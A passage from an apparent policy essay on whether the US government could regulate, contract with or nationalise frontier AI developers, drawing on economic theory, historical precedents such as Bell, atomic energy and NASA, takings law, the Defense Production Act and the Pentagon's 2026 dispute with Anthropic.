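| The ideal | Gains $1 | Loses $1 | Gains $1 |
| Private owner | Gains $1 | Loses nothing | Gains 50 cents |
| Public manager | Gains 25 cents | Loses 25 cents | Gains 25 cents |

In a hypothetical case, a developer could shorten its safety tests without breaking any rule. This would save $100 million, reduce safety by an amount the public values at $90 million, and take $20 million worth of effort to arrange. The public as a whole would be $10 million worse off. A private owner would gain $80 million and do it. A public manager would receive a quarter of the $10 million left after subtracting the safety loss from the savings. That is too little to justify the effort, so the manager would leave the tests alone.

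Suppose a new way of monitoring AI models would be worth $100 million and take $30 million of effort. A private owner would receive $50 million and go ahead. A public manager would receive only $25 million and would not, so the public would lose a safety improvement worth far more than it would have cost. In this model, public managers innovate too little in every area, including safety.

In Hart and colleagues' model, costs are always lower under private ownership, while quality can be higher or lower. Public ownership is clearly better only when cost-cutting does nearly as much harm as it saves, and either new ideas matter little or public staff have about as much reason to pursue them as a private owner. A prison might meet these conditions, but a frontier developer does not, because new ideas and quality that a contract can't specify both matter a great deal. The theory makes a better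 case for the state to do particular jobs, such as deciding whether an AI model is too dangerous to release, where the main danger is skipped work. The case is weaker for building the next AI model, where the main danger is too few ideas.

Several of the paper's assumptions do not hold for AI developers. In the paper, the government is the only customer and has only one supplier, whereas AI developers compete for millions of customers. Hart and colleagues accept that a private supplier faces the right incentives if customers can judge quality and suppliers compete, because each cut in quality lowers the price it can charge. Customers can judge fairly well whether an AI model writes good software, but they have much less reason to care whether it helps a stranger break into somebody else's network. Competition therefore gives developers the right incentive to make models useful but does little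 for the safety of bystanders.

The model also assumes that cost-cutting never does more harm than the savings are worth. That is reasonable for prisons, but a hasty release could save an AI developer a few hundred million dollars and cause much greater damage. Dropping the assumption strengthens the case for public control over dangerous releases.

A prison's purpose also stays the same over a five-year contract, whereas a developer's product can change completely in that time. Nobody can write terms for abilities that do not exist yet, so the contract leaves more of the quality unspecified. Hart and colleagues point out that any regulation can be seen as an incomplete contract, so a fixed list of safety rules would have the same gaps. But rapid change also makes innovation more valuable, so it adds to the arguments on both sides.

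Hart and colleagues first assume an honest government, then consider two kinds of self-interested politician. A politician who wants votes from public-sector unions keeps too much work inside the government. A politician who takes bribes hands too much to private companies, because they will pay for the right to run a profitable service. AI developers employ few people and unions have little presence there, so nationalising one would probably win few votes. But contracts, sites and permits are worth billions to the companies that get them. If American officials wanted to exploit the AI industry for themselves, these two models suggest that they would leave it in private hands and keep the power to choose who benefits.

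## What happened when the state controlled or shared other industries?

Economic models can show how political control might damage a company, but not how often it does. American history offers some evidence. The federal government regulated the Bell telephone company as a monopoly, owned the entire atomic energy industry, set the railways' prices, backed the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and paid private companies to develop rockets that could carry its cargo into space. Economists and historians have documented these five cases well, and each shows a different kind of state involvement, but they are not a representative sample, and a different list could suggest a different conclusion. Adding the interstate highways, which governments own, would make the state look better, while adding the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress set up in 1980 to subsidise substitutes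 for oil and abolished within six years, would make it look worse.

### The Bell System

For much of the twentieth century, most Americans had no choice of telephone company. In 1956 the Bell System, owned by American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T), controlled 85 per cent of local telephone facilities and 98 per cent of long-distance ones. Its local companies bought their equipment from Bell's own manufacturer, Western Electric, which had more than 90 per cent of that market. Regulators capped Bell's profit at a permitted return on its capital.

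Scientists at Bell's research arm, Bell Laboratories, invented the transistor and the solar cell, which is the best evidence that a utility can innovate. Regulation gave Bell little reason to cut research, and the laboratories' staff grew from 6,000 in 1950 to 15,000 in 1965. But Bell also had little reason to hurry its discoveries to market. In 1934 the Federal Communications Commission reported that Bell used only 4,225 of the 9,255 patents it owned or controlled. Bell's engineers worked out the idea of the cellular telephone in 1947, but the first commercial network in America did not open until 1983, partly because the commission took years to assign the radio frequencies.

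In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from the rest of Bell. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Pentagon defended Bell, which it relied on for military research and for running Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. With the Pentagon's support, Bell got the case frozen during the Korean War, and the Defense Secretary later wrote that a separation would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The Attorney General invited Bell to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". The 1956 settlement, a consent decree, broadly followed Bell's proposal. Bell kept Western Electric, but it had to stay out of other industries and license its 7,820 existing patents for free, having previously charged between 1 and 6 per cent of the sale price.

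Watzinger and colleagues tested whether the free licences led other companies to invent more. A patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so the researchers counted citations. They compared 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents from other companies, matched by year, technical class and number of citations received by 1949. The two groups drew citations at almost the same rate until 1954. Citations to Bell's patents pulled ahead in 1955, when companies could have learned the likely terms of the settlement, and stayed ahead until about 1960, when the average Bell patent in the group expired.

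Other companies cited each Bell patent an average of 0.135 times a year between 1955 and 1960, 17 per cent more than the 0.115 times expected without the decree. Start-ups and individual inventors increased their citations by 32 per cent, and larger, older companies by only about 6 per cent. Four companies, including General Electric and RCA, already had patent agreements with Bell and gained nothing from the decree. Their citations did not rise, so a general surge of interest in Bell's technology is unlikely to explain the increase. Watzinger and colleagues valued the extra patents at up to $5.7 billion, an upper limit that assumes nobody would have made these inventions otherwise.

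The gain came entirely from outside telecommunications. About 58 per cent of Bell's patents were mainly useful in industries where Bell did not compete, and there the free licences helped newcomers. In telephone equipment, Bell's local companies were still the main customers and refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric had not made, so rivals could use Bell's technology but had almost nobody to sell to.

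That changed in 1984, when a second antitrust suit separated the local companies from the rest of Bell, although the Pentagon had again pressed for a settlement. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared the technologies in which Bell had worked with similar ones in which it had not. Patenting in Bell's fields rose by 19 per cent (margin of error 7 to 31 per cent). Bell itself produced about 24 per cent fewer patents, but as many important ones as before. Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986.

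Frontier developers have no monopoly like Bell's, so breaking one up would not open a closed market in the same way. The 1956 remedy would also be hard to copy. Patents describe inventions publicly, so a competent engineer with a licence could start work from one, but AI developers keep their methods secret. An order to share model weights would give away dangerous abilities along with useful ones. Bell's refusal to connect rivals is more relevant to cloud computing, where a company that owns both the data centres and a developer could favour its own models. The Pentagon's role is the most relevant part of the Bell case. Because the Pentagon depended on Bell for security work, it helped to delay a reform for almost thirty years, and on this evidence that reform increased invention.

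### Atomic energy

Congress first put atomic energy under full state ownership. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a five-member Atomic Energy Commission control of the technology that the wartime Manhattan Project had developed. According to *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-62*, a history from today's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the law created "a virtual government monopoly" and did not allow private, commercial uses.

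The monopoly produced the weapons that Congress wanted. The United States had a handful of atomic bombs in 1946 and more than a thousand by 1954, and it tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. But there was almost no commercial development of nuclear power between 1946 and 1954, which vLex's *Nuclear Power* attributes to the federal monopoly over reactors and fuel.

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors under federal licence and directed the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage them. *Atomic Energy Acts*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, so extreme secrecy no longer protected an American lead. Republicans, who now held the presidency, had also favoured private ownership for years. The country's first full-scale nuclear power station opened in 1957 at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, where a private electricity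 company ran a government-owned reactor.

It is hard to say how much the government's monopoly delayed nuclear power, because coal was cheap and electricity companies were cautious even after the monopoly ended in 1954. To get them to build reactors, the government shared the cost of early ones, and in 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability for an accident at $560 million, with taxpayers covering all but $60 million of that.

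The government also kept the weapons laboratories, though contractors ran them. It owned the buildings, set the tasks and paid the bills, while the contractors employed the scientists. AT&T managed Sandia from 1949 without taking a profit, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. A national AI project could work this way. The laboratories' record suggests that the arrangement would suit secret research for a single customer, but it offers little guidance on serving millions of customers who can go elsewhere.

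After 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission had two conflicting jobs, promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. According to NRC's *Our History*, the commission tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back the industry, which was difficult in a new field. Congress split the two jobs in 1974. The government's AI testing centre, whose new name includes both "Advancing Innovation" and "Standards", could face the same conflict.

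In 1946 the US government already owned the nuclear factories, the materials and much of the knowledge, so it had little to take from private companies. Frontier AI, by contrast, was developed by private companies, and hospitals and software firms already build on it. A government can lock away uranium, but anyone can copy a model's weights within hours once they are released or leaked. The Soviet Union took four years after the war to build its first bomb, whereas Chinese developers already offer capable models for anyone to download, so an American AI monopoly would lose some of the value of secrecy from the start.

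### The railways

The railways moved from tight state control to much greater freedom. For most of the century after federal regulation began in 1887, the Interstate Commerce Commission supervised the railways' prices and decided whether they could close a line. During the high inflation of the 1970s, railways had to wait for permission to raise prices that no longer covered their costs, and had to keep running lines that carried little traffic. Nine companies went bankrupt, though regulation was not the only cause, since trucks using publicly funded roads were also taking their customers.

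Price control then led towards state ownership, which may happen when a state holds prices too low for too long. After several railways in the Northeast failed, Congress reorganised them in the 1970s into Conrail, a federally controlled company that the government sold in 1987, according to the Cato Institute. *The Success of the Staggers Rail Act of 1980*, a Brookings Institution paper, notes that many observers feared the rest of the industry could follow unless its profits improved.

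The Staggers Act of 1980 let railways set their own prices wherever competition protected customers, and let them sign private contracts. By the mid-1990s the regulator controlled the price of only about 16 per cent of traffic. Figures in the Federal Railroad Administration's *Impact of the Staggers Rail Act of 1980* show how the industry changed over the following two decades.

| Measure | Before the Act | After the Act |
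|---|---|---|
| Freight prices after inflation | Rose by nearly 3 per cent a year, 1975–80 | Fell by 1 to 2 per cent a year |
| Return on investment | 2 per cent on average in the 1970s | About 7 per cent |
| Railways' share of freight | Fell from 56.1 to 37.5 per cent in 30 years | Recovered to 41.7 per cent |

At those rates, a shipment that cost $100 in 1980 would have cost between $64 and $80 in 2002, after inflation. The railways spent $364 billion on capital improvements and maintenance between 1980 and 2002, and the rate of train accidents fell by 68 per cent. Productivity gains had cut costs by more than $17 billion by 1995, and competition made the railways pass an estimated 80 per cent of the savings to customers through lower prices and better service.

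The Act was only one reason railway costs fell. In *Impacts of the Staggers Rail Act of 1980*, GAO, Congress's audit office, judged the cuts "at least partially attributable" to it. Double-stacked containers and long trains carrying a single bulk cargo also lowered costs, though railways used them more readily once they could negotiate a price with each customer.

The gains did not last either. The National Academies' *Modernizing Freight Rail Regulation* (2015) found that prices had been rising faster than inflation since 2000 and that productivity was growing more slowly, because the railways had already made the easiest improvements. Mergers had also reduced several dozen large railways to seven. A customer with only one railway nearby could still challenge a price only if it exceeded 180 per cent of the shipment's "variable cost", and the regulator had no sound way to calculate that.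 Most of a railway's costs, such as track, are shared by all its traffic. When officials divided them among individual shipments, a quarter of the traffic appeared to be priced below its variable cost.

A commission that set AI prices would run into the same problem, because one training run serves every customer and no formula can determine how much of its cost belongs to a particular query. But railways in 1980 had too much track and too few customers, while developers in 2026 cannot build data centres fast enough. Developers also set their own prices already, so the Staggers Act is evidence against adding price control but not a model for reform. The Act freed prices and routes but left federal safety regulation in place, and accidents fell while that regulation continued, so the railways do not support a case against testing AI models.

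### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Congress created Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy home loans from lenders, which could then lend the money again. Private shareholders owned both companies and kept the profits, while federal charters gave the companies advantages such as a line of credit at the Treasury. Their bonds stated that the government did not guarantee them, but investors believed it would rescue the companies, partly because it had helped similar institutions before. *The Rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (Frame, Fuster and colleagues, 2015) reports that this belief let the companies borrow at 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points less than their own finances justified. On the $1.1 trillion of home loans and related securities they held in 2007, a saving of 0.3 points would be worth about $3.3 billion a year. Home buyers received part of the benefit through lower mortgage rates.

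Cheap borrowing encouraged the companies to grow, and the rules did little to restrain them. Their share of American mortgage debt rose from 7 per cent in 1981 to 40 per cent in 2007. The law required them to hold only $2.50 of capital for every $100 of assets, and 45 cents for every $100 of loans they guaranteed for others. Their safety regulator could not change those minimums and depended on Congress for its budget each year. Between 1996 and 2007, another part of the same government department raised the quota for lending to people on low and moderate incomes from 40 to 55 per cent of the loans the companies bought. Frame and colleagues think the quotas gave the companies political cover to expand and take more risk. Reformers who wanted to restrain the companies had to answer the charge that they were attacking home ownership.

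By mid-2008 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had about $54 billion of capital against mortgage risks of roughly $5.5 trillion, so a 1 per cent loss would have wiped out their capital. House prices were falling across the country. In September a new regulator placed both companies in conservatorship, taking control of them and replacing their chief executives. The Treasury put in $187.5 billion over the next few years and took the right to buy 79.9 per cent of their ordinary shares. Existing shareholders lost almost everything, but bondholders, who had relied on a guarantee that did not officially exist, were paid in full.

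Frame and colleagues consider the rescue right in the circumstances, because banks and foreign central banks held so many of these bonds that a default could have spread the crisis. Taxpayers also got back more cash than they put in, since the companies had paid the Treasury about $300 billion in dividends by 2019. But the rescue did not produce a way out, and by 2026 the government had controlled both companies for 18 years. In 2012 it changed the rescue's terms and began taking all the companies' profits. Shareholders sued, and in July 2026 an appeals court upheld their award of about $812 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review* (2026). Mueller (2026) reports in *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected to address the companies' ownership "the next year,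 the year after". The government's stake in Intel should be easier to sell, because Intel's managers still run the company.

AI developers pose less risk to the financial system than Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did, because banks around the world do not hold trillions of dollars of the developers' debt. Their lenders also still worry about losses, as the high price of insuring CoreWeave's debt shows, and do not appear to treat a federal rescue as certain. But David Sacks's statement ruling out a rescue is less conclusive than he suggested. Fannie Mae's bonds also stated that the government did not guarantee them, and investors ignored this because they thought the company was too important to fail. Lenders could reach the same conclusion about an AI developer if its models ran inside the Pentagon and its data centres supported local power companies.

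### NASA's cargo flights

In 2006 NASA was planning to retire the Space Shuttle, so it needed a new way to supply the International Space Station. Under its Commercial Orbital Transportation Services programme, it agreed milestones with each company, such as a design review or a test flight, and paid a fixed sum when the company completed one. The companies put in their own money, owned the rockets and could sell flights to other customers. NASA first chose Rocketplane Kistler and SpaceX. Rocketplane Kistler failed to raise the private money it had promised, so NASA ended its agreement in 2007, after paying it about $32 million, and brought in Orbital Sciences. SpaceX reached the station in 2012 and Orbital in 2013.

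NASA spent only a few hundred million dollars on the part of the programme that went towards SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, according to Zapata's *The Opportunity in Commercial Approaches for Future NASA Deep Space Exploration Elements*. NASA used its standard cost model to estimate what the rocket would have cost under a traditional contract, in which the government pays a company's costs plus a fee. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) reports initial estimates of $3.98 billion with NASA's traditional methods and $1.70 billion with a more commercial approach. After visiting SpaceX, NASA corrected its inputs, which had, for example, counted some of the structure's weight as electronics. The new estimates were $1.38 billion for a traditional contract and $443 million for a fixed-price one, including two test flights.

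The corrections cut NASA's estimate of the traditional cost by $2.6 billion, far more than the $939 million that fixed prices were supposed to save. That saving is partly an assumption. NASA added a fee, programme support and a reserve for overruns, together worth $483 million, to the traditional estimate but not to the fixed-price one. This explains about half of the saving. The rest comes from model settings that give traditional projects more oversight, less stable requirements and less efficient teams. The model's database also had no commercial projects, as NASA noted in another presentation, so the model can't show how much money the approach saved.

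SpaceX put the cost of developing Falcon 9 at about $300 million, below NASA's lowest estimate. It credited a smaller workforce, fewer layers of management and making most parts itself, since it reckoned that each dollar sent to a subcontractor really cost $3 to $5. American companies launched none of the world's commercial satellites in 2011 and about two-thirds of them in 2017, mostly because of SpaceX.

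The programme still left SpaceX dependent on the government in some ways. In December 2008, when the company had almost run out of money, it won a competition for a $1.6 billion NASA cargo contract, without which it might not have survived. In June 2025 President Trump threatened SpaceX's government contracts during a quarrel with its founder, Elon Musk. Musk replied that he would retire the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts, then withdrew the threat within hours. Paying for results kept officials out of the rocket's design, but political disputes could still threaten the company's contracts. This matters directly to AI because SpaceX now owns xAI.

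NASA could also specify exactly what it wanted, and everyone could see whether the cargo had arrived. No contract can define a safe AI model that precisely, so the approach suits narrower jobs better. The government could pay a fixed sum to any company whose defences withstood a simulated foreign intelligence attack, or pay for secure data centres on delivery. It would have less influence over AI developers than it had over SpaceX, though, because the developers already have millions of private customers.

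### Rivals, orders and losses

The five arrangements differ in whether the company had rivals, how the state dealt with it and who paid when things went wrong.

| Case | Rivals | What the state did | Who bore the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell before 1984 | Very few in telephones | Capped the profit | Mainly telephone customers |
| Atomic energy, 1946–54 | None at home | Owned the industry | Taxpayers |
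| Railways before 1980 | Trucks and other railways | Controlled prices and routes | Shareholders, then taxpayers |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Each other and private lenders | Set quotas and implied a guarantee | Shareholders, then taxpayers |
| NASA's cargo programme | A second supplier | Paid for completed milestones | Mostly the companies |

The best evidence for the value of rivals comes from Bell, because the 1956 decree applied to all its patents on the same day. Invention increased where newcomers could reach customers but not where Bell controlled the market, so the licence terms cannot explain the difference. But rivals alone are not enough. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac competed, yet they made the same bet on house prices and failed in the same month. AI developers share suppliers and investors, so they could also get into trouble together.

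Paying for results worked well for NASA. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also had measurable targets, but they could meet their quotas by investing in riskier loans, and the quotas did not measure that risk. A government that rewards developers for passing a safety test would have to keep changing the test, or it would encourage them to get better at passing it without making their models safer.

Success and failure match who bore the losses a little more closely. SpaceX had to pay for its own overruns and kept its costs low, while Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could borrow cheaply against the public's money and grew until they failed. But the atomic weapons programme spent taxpayers' money throughout and still delivered what the government ordered. Five cases are too few to separate these influences, especially as companies with real competitors also tend to pay for their own mistakes.

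Of the five industries, only atomic energy put large numbers of bystanders at risk from a single failure, so its dangers are the closest to those that people fear from AI. When Congress ended the state's monopoly on atomic energy, it let private companies build and own reactors but still required them to have a federal licence to run one.

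## Could Washington take over a developer outright?

A takeover of an AI developer would mean acquiring private property, unlike the nationalisation of atomic energy in 1946. The Constitution allows this, but generally only if Congress authorises it and taxpayers pay the owners.

### Purchase and eminent domain

The government could offer shareholders a price they would accept. If they refused, it could turn to eminent domain, its power to take private property without the owner's consent. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment limits this power to "public use" and requires "just compensation". *Kohl v. United States* (1875), a dispute over land for a post office in Cincinnati, confirmed that the federal government has this power. Officials need an act of Congress to use it, and no current act provides for taking an AI company.

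An anonymous legal analysis, *The Nationalization of AI Labs* (2026), seems too cautious in suggesting that a takeover would test the limits of "public use". In its most disputed ruling on public use, *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a city take people's homes for private redevelopment. A government that kept an AI developer and used its models for defence would have a more traditional claim to public use.

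The cost is a bigger problem, because courts normally award an owner the market value. Buying OpenAI at its November 2026 valuation would cost $1.25 trillion, which is about $3,640 for each US resident and 140 times what Washington paid for its stake in Intel. Borrowing that money at 4 per cent would cost $50 billion a year in interest, and OpenAI still spends more than it earns. Press reports cited by Common Dreams valued Anthropic at nearly $2 trillion before its share sale, so buying both companies would cost more than $3 trillion.

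If the government took only the model weights and training methods, it would probably still have to pay, because the Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. The weights and methods have no market price, and owners can sue for compensation after the taking, so Congress might authorise a takeover without knowing how much it would cost. Sanders's bill would avoid a purchase by collecting half of each company's shares as a tax. Congressional researchers warned that this could also face a constitutional challenge, IANS reports.

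### A president acting alone

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike, so President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. No act of Congress authorised this, so Truman relied on his constitutional powers as chief executive and commander-in-chief. The steel companies' presidents stayed on as managers, answerable to the government. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had exceeded his powers. The owners got their mills back, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

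Justice Robert Jackson wrote a separate opinion, and courts still use its test. He argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done:

- If Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president must rely on the office's own powers in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends on circumstances.
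- If the action goes against the will of Congress, the president's power is "at its lowest ebb", and a court will uphold it only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson thought Truman had gone against the will of Congress. In 1947 lawmakers had considered letting presidents seize plants to stop strikes, but instead gave them a way to delay strikes through the courts. The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 did contain a power to requisition property, but the government's lawyers called its procedure too slow for the crisis.

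The same reasoning would count against a president who seized OpenAI by order. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a guide for lawmakers, reports that Congress let the DPA's requisition power lapse in 1953 and repealed it in 2009. A court could read that history as a refusal to give the president this power. But the outcome isn't certain, because in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) the Supreme Court treated Congress's long tolerance of a presidential practice as a kind of consent.

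The president might also be able to use section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which lets the government take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for military supplies. Congress wrote it for factories producing "articles or materials", and it is doubtful whether an AI model counts as either.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

In September 2026 President Trump cited the Defense Production Act as one of the existing laws he thought sufficient to rein in AI. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, also reports that experts regarded the law as untested on frontier models and that it was due to expire in December. Congress has renewed it more than 50 times, sometimes after letting it lapse.

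Title I of the Defense Production Act lets officials give a defence contract a priority rating, which obliges the company to fill it before its other orders. The Pentagon does this in nearly all eligible contracts. Officials can also require a company that is able to fill such a contract to accept it. Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks defence requires. The government used this power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, but has rarely used it since.

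A priority order could put the government first in the queue for an AI developer's model or a cloud company's chips. Officials can also prioritise a contract between two private companies when a defence order depends on it, so they could move one developer's chip order ahead of its rivals' without owning any of the companies.

Title III of the Defense Production Act covers financial support, including loans, guarantees and purchases. The Pentagon used it to buy its shares in MP Materials, although the text doesn't mention shares.

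Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, used it to make developers report on their largest training runs, their safety tests and their model weights. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, objected that the act was meant for producing, stockpiling and prioritising goods. Withholding information can bring a fine of up to $10,000, about what OpenAI earned every 13 seconds in March 2026, and up to a year in prison.

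Lawyers' doubts concern orders to change a model or the terms on which a company sells it. Rozenshtein (2026) examined the legality of such orders in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened the company with the act in February. Their legality depends on whether officials are demanding an existing product or a new one.

| Demand | The government's case | The company's case |
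|---|---|---|
| Faster access to an existing model | Title I plainly covers priority orders | Very weak |
| The same model without its usage restrictions | The model is unchanged, and the president may allocate services on his own conditions | The restrictions are part of the service, and no customer can buy it without them |
| A retrained model with its safeguards removed | The DPA's definition of services includes developing critical technology | The rules normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply |

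Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government on usage restrictions. Ordering a developer to retrain its model is harder to justify, partly because of the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before they read a law as giving officials vast powers. The Supreme Court recently used that doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. A developer could also argue that its training decisions are a form of speech, so an order to remove safeguards would force it to express values it rejects. The courts have not settled that question.

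A company might give in before a judge decided any of this. Refusing a formal order would risk criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expects the company to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, which judges can do within days.

Lawmakers have considered narrower powers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a House bill would allow priority orders only during a declared emergency and would keep government shareholdings acquired under the DPA below 15 per cent. A committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026. But the emergency rule would restrain a president only slightly, because presidents can declare national emergencies themselves.

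### Earlier takeovers and how they ended

American governments have taken over private companies many times, mostly in wartime and mostly for a few years. TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026) mentions an 1862 law that let the president seize railways and telegraph lines when public safety required it.

President Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917, under a law Congress passed in 1916. The government ran them as one system and promised each owner a yearly payment based on its average operating income over three earlier years. It returned the railways in March 1920, after losing more than $1 billion. That payment formula would not work for OpenAI, which has no profits to average and is valued on what investors expect it to earn.

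During the Second World War, President Roosevelt seized meat-packing and petroleum plants, often to end labour disputes. Some stayed under government control after the war, but the owners generally got their property back. In 2009 the Treasury took about 60 per cent of General Motors, which was bankrupt and needed the money. The Treasury sold its last shares in 2013 and recovered over $10 billion less than it had put in.

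The wartime seizures were workable partly because the government wanted the railways and factories to keep doing what they already did. A takeover that kept an AI developer running but slowed its research would leave the government with an ageing product.

### Staff, know-how and rented computers

The government can take a company's property but not its employees. Title I of the Defense Production Act excludes employment contracts, so officials could order a developer to fill a contract but could not order its engineers to stay. California law generally allows staff to join a competitor. jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier developer, writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that many leading researchers are already rich. These researchers most need a reason to stay, but their wealth makes them the hardest to keep with money.

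Some of what a developer's staff know isn't written down. Training a model involves guesses about settings, hurried judgements and experiments that succeed for reasons nobody understands. A team also has to work well together. Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind on pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but by early 2026 it had not rejoined the leaders. This is only one company's experience, but it suggests that even a buyer with plenty of money can't easily assemble a frontier team.

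jhallard imagines what would happen if the government forced a developer to remove safeguards from its model. The work takes twice as long as usual, and three or four senior people leave within a month. Reorganisation then slows other teams, investors begin to worry, and the government has to guarantee the company's computing bills. It ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. The story is invented and assumes a hostile workforce. The Manhattan Project recruited excellent scientists for a wartime cause, and a government that persuaded researchers of an emergency could do better than jhallard expects. The know-how problem should also shrink as models do more of the work of building their successors, because a seized model would bring some of that ability with it.

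Foreign employees would be a problem for a classified project. Security clearances normally require US citizenship, and American developers employ many researchers from abroad. Officials can make exceptions. Enrico Fermi was an Italian citizen when his team started the first nuclear reactor in 1942, while Italy and the United States were at war. But Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the Manhattan Project with the British team, passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union.

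Developers also rent much of their computing power. If the government bought OpenAI, it would take over the lease on the Ohio campus and owe the rent, but it would not own the buildings. This looks like the easiest obstacle to overcome, because a Title I order could require data centre owners to serve the government first.

### Control without ownership

The government might gain control of frontier AI without buying a developer. It could reserve the newest models for itself, or ban private companies from training models above a certain size and run the only permitted project. TBPN Digest compares a ban on private training to the prohibition on private nuclear weapons. Airport screening is another precedent. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress made it a federal job without buying the security companies that had been doing it.

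A ban could cost the government much less than a purchase. To decide whether a regulation is a taking that requires compensation, courts weigh the owner's loss, investors' expectations and the nature of the government's action, under a test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). Governments have won even when the losses were severe. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking in one district, although the owner said it cut his land's value from $800,000 to $60,000. Developers would have a better argument about expectations, since investors put in huge sums while officials encouraged them to build, but they still could not count on compensation close to their market value.

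A ban on private frontier research would make it harder for staff to leave, because the government project would be the only legal place in America to do that work. Researchers could still go abroad, retire or work on smaller models. The ban would require an act of Congress and would not stop foreign developers. The government would also have to decide what to do about the companies and hospitals that rely on commercial models.

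Exclusive access is harder to arrange under existing law. A priority order puts the government first in the queue but does not make it the only customer. To ration a product in the civilian market under the allocation power, the president must find that it is scarce, essential to defence and unobtainable without serious disruption. The government could instead pay a developer to stop selling to anyone else. For OpenAI, that would have meant replacing more than $25 billion in annual revenue at the March 2026 rate. That is about half the yearly interest on the purchase price, and it would rise as the company grew. These methods could give the government control, but the developer would no longer be under commercial pressure to improve its models.

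### Proposals in Congress

Some commentators want the government to own the companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. A Senate bill from September 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, raises the possibility more cautiously. The bill, by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department that would, among other tasks, develop options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Developers would have to supply their code and model weights on request, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day if they released a model without complying.

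As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* listed no action on the bill since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. Like Sanders's bill, it will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes. Hawley does not seem to want the takeover that his bill would have officials study. He told Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, that he was "not a huge fan" of "big government owning Big Tech" and would rather break the companies up.

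## What did the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic show?

For almost two years the US government got what it wanted from Anthropic by paying for it. Anthropic says it was the first AI developer to put frontier models on classified government networks, in June 2024. Military and intelligence staff used its Claude models to analyse intelligence, plan operations and support cyber operations. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon (the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War) signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other American AI companies.

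Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's lawsuits, described the arrangement in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence officials gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The military used Claude Gov, a version built for national security work, under a usage policy that allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see what the military asked the model, so it relied on the military's contractual promise to follow them. Nobody at the Pentagon recorded a supply-chain concern about the company before March 2026.

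### The two exceptions

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons.

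Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons because it did not think today's models were reliable enough, and said that using them this way would endanger American troops as well as civilians. It objected to mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. In emails to the Pentagon, Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. A person's location records, purchases and online posts may each reveal little, but a model could combine them for millions of people at once. He said the company was not second-guessing the military's expertise, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

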